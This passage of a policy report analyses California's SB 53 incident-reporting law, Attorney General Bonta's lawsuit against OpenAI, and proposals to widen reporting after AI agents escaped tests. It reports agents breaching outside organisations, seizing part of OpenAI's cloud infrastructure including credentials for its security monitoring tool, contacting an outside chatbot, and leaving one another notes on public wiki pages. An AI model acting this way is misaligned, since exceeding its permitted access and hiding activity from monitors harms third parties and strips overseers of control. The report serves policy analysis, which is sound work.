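Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Meta disclosed a similar escape soon afterwards. None of these cases triggered SB 53 either, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's disclosure of the September episode.

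OpenAI took one day to announce the attack that another company had already made public, but about ten weeks to describe the escape that only its own staff had seen. Two cases are weak evidence, and OpenAI may not have recognised the importance of the earlier one. Still, a reporting duty should shorten the delay when only the company knows about an incident, because nobody outside is pressing it for an answer.

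The table omits breaches of health databases. In the introduction to its complaint, California mentions attacks by OpenAI's agents on foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, but gives no dates. The filing also names Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK.

### California's lawsuit

State officials could begin inquiries without SB 53. By 4 August, fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Alabama's Attorney General issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena by 2 October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing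 cybersecurity incident notices*).

On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state ask a court to end a condition that endangers the community, such as a factory polluting a river.

Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight. He also says the company misled the public by claiming it monitored such tests closely. He wants civil penalties and a court order making OpenAI change its practices. The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

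In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 of these incidents when he sued, leaving more than 50 unknown to the public. The incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and some may have been minor. A developer that looks harder for problems will also find more of them.

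Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. He says it answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand its models' behaviour and would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office. He also said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That complaint about fairness is reasonable, but it would be a weak defence if the allegations about OpenAI's own testing are true.

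Nuisance law may not fit this case well. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face attack is over, that it has tightened its controls, and that nothing remains for a court to stop. The state could respond by pointing to the episode of 20 September, which happened after OpenAI had strengthened its security. Bonta alleges that OpenAI detected the agent's escape within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours, IBTimes UK reports. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In one case, paint companies had to pay to remove lead paint from homes because they had promoted it despite knowing the danger.

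### Why the suit does not rest on SB 53's penalty

The complaint's first page cites the unfair-competition and nuisance statutes as the basis for the case, not SB 53. This is consistent with the view of the Office of Emergency Services. If OpenAI did not have to report the attack, Bonta cannot fine it for failing to do so.

SB 53 also lets Bonta seek penalties when a large developer breaks its published safety framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risk. His allegations about broken internal policies and misleading assurances sound similar. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI in February of breaking its framework when it released another model. OpenAI disputed the group's reading. Bonta may yet use such an argument under the Unfair Competition Law, where a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice.

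But the general laws give him two advantages that SB 53 does not clearly offer. He does not have to show that OpenAI's statements concerned a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it, and he can ask the court to change how OpenAI tests its models. One disadvantage is that the Unfair Competition Law's penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million, as O'Melveny notes. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every person OpenAI had misled.

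If SB 53 had required reports of all these incidents and OpenAI had concealed 50 of them, the maximum penalty would have been $50 million. The actual maximum was zero because the Act did not require the reports. The narrow definition therefore weakened the incentive to report far more than the cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million did.

The suit also shows how the state obtains information when no report is due. Bonta is relying on general law, much as federal prosecutors did against Toyota. General law can be used to punish a company, but a case begins only after someone has noticed a problem. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack and announced it, Bonta might have had no reason to ask how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

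### Proposals to widen the duty

OpenAI itself published a request for a stricter law on 22 August, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. It wanted California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get around another organisation's security and expose its confidential data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger security throughout a model's development.

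Several reports treated the request as a reversal. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. But Diario TI points out that OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom about state AI rules did not mention SB 53 by name.

The request covers only monitoring. A developer could monitor its models, find a serious escape and still not have to report it to the state unless the Legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI's wording would be narrow even if it were used as a reporting trigger, because it requires both a bypassed control and a threat to a third party's confidential information.

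In his order of 18 September, Newsom asked for advice on extending the reporting definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The table compares how the two proposals might apply to known events.

| Event | OpenAI's wording, if used as a reporting trigger | The order's "loss-of-control incidents" |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
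| Agents take over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, 19 July | No, unless they could also reach a third party's secrets | Probably |
| Agent contacts an outside chatbot, 20 September | Probably not | Probably |
| Agents leave notes for each other on public wiki pages | Probably not | Unclear |

The takeover of OpenAI's own systems is the most important difference. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An agent with those credentials might hide later attacks, so a regulator would want to know about the access even if no other company had lost data.

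The recommendations came out on 18 November, two days after Bonta sued. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency proposed expanding incident reporting. The agency also wants the state to set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, order emergency shutdowns and cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. The announcement does not specify which incidents would become reportable.

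Newsom cannot make these changes alone because the Legislature would have to amend SB 53. His term ends in early January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign an amendment. There was no sign of an amendment by the start of December.

Some critics think California lost its best chance in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. This is plausible, because that bill's list of incidents, like the one in the first version of the RAISE Act, included unrequested autonomous behaviour and failures of technical controls. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that SB 1047's mandatory audits could have helped too. SB 53 originally required audits as well, but only from 2030, which would have been too late to help in 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy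 and Consumer Protection lists that requirement among the provisions Wiener dropped in response to opposition.

The main objection to a wider definition came from the Office of Emergency Services, which said the state does not need a report on every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. But a law can exclude ordinary break-ins by covering only cases in which a model acts outside the limits its developer set. If five developers each had 80 such cases a year, the Office would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week, which a small technical staff could read. The number would grow as companies ran more agents, so the Office might eventually need to accept summaries of the minor cases, as the FDA does for many device malfunctions.

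Other critics want Congress to act instead of the states. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing SB 1047 and that federal regulation would be better. A national law would spare developers from filing under several different definitions. But waiting for one is risky, because Congress has not passed any of the pending bills and agents have already attacked other organisations' systems.

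Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws proposed a temporary safety pact on 4 September, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They asked the leading developers to negotiate limits on the pace of development among themselves and let third parties verify them. They said the pact should not replace legislation. Outside verification could uncover unreported incidents, but California's Office would still depend on what each developer chose to disclose unless the pact also required reports to a public authority.
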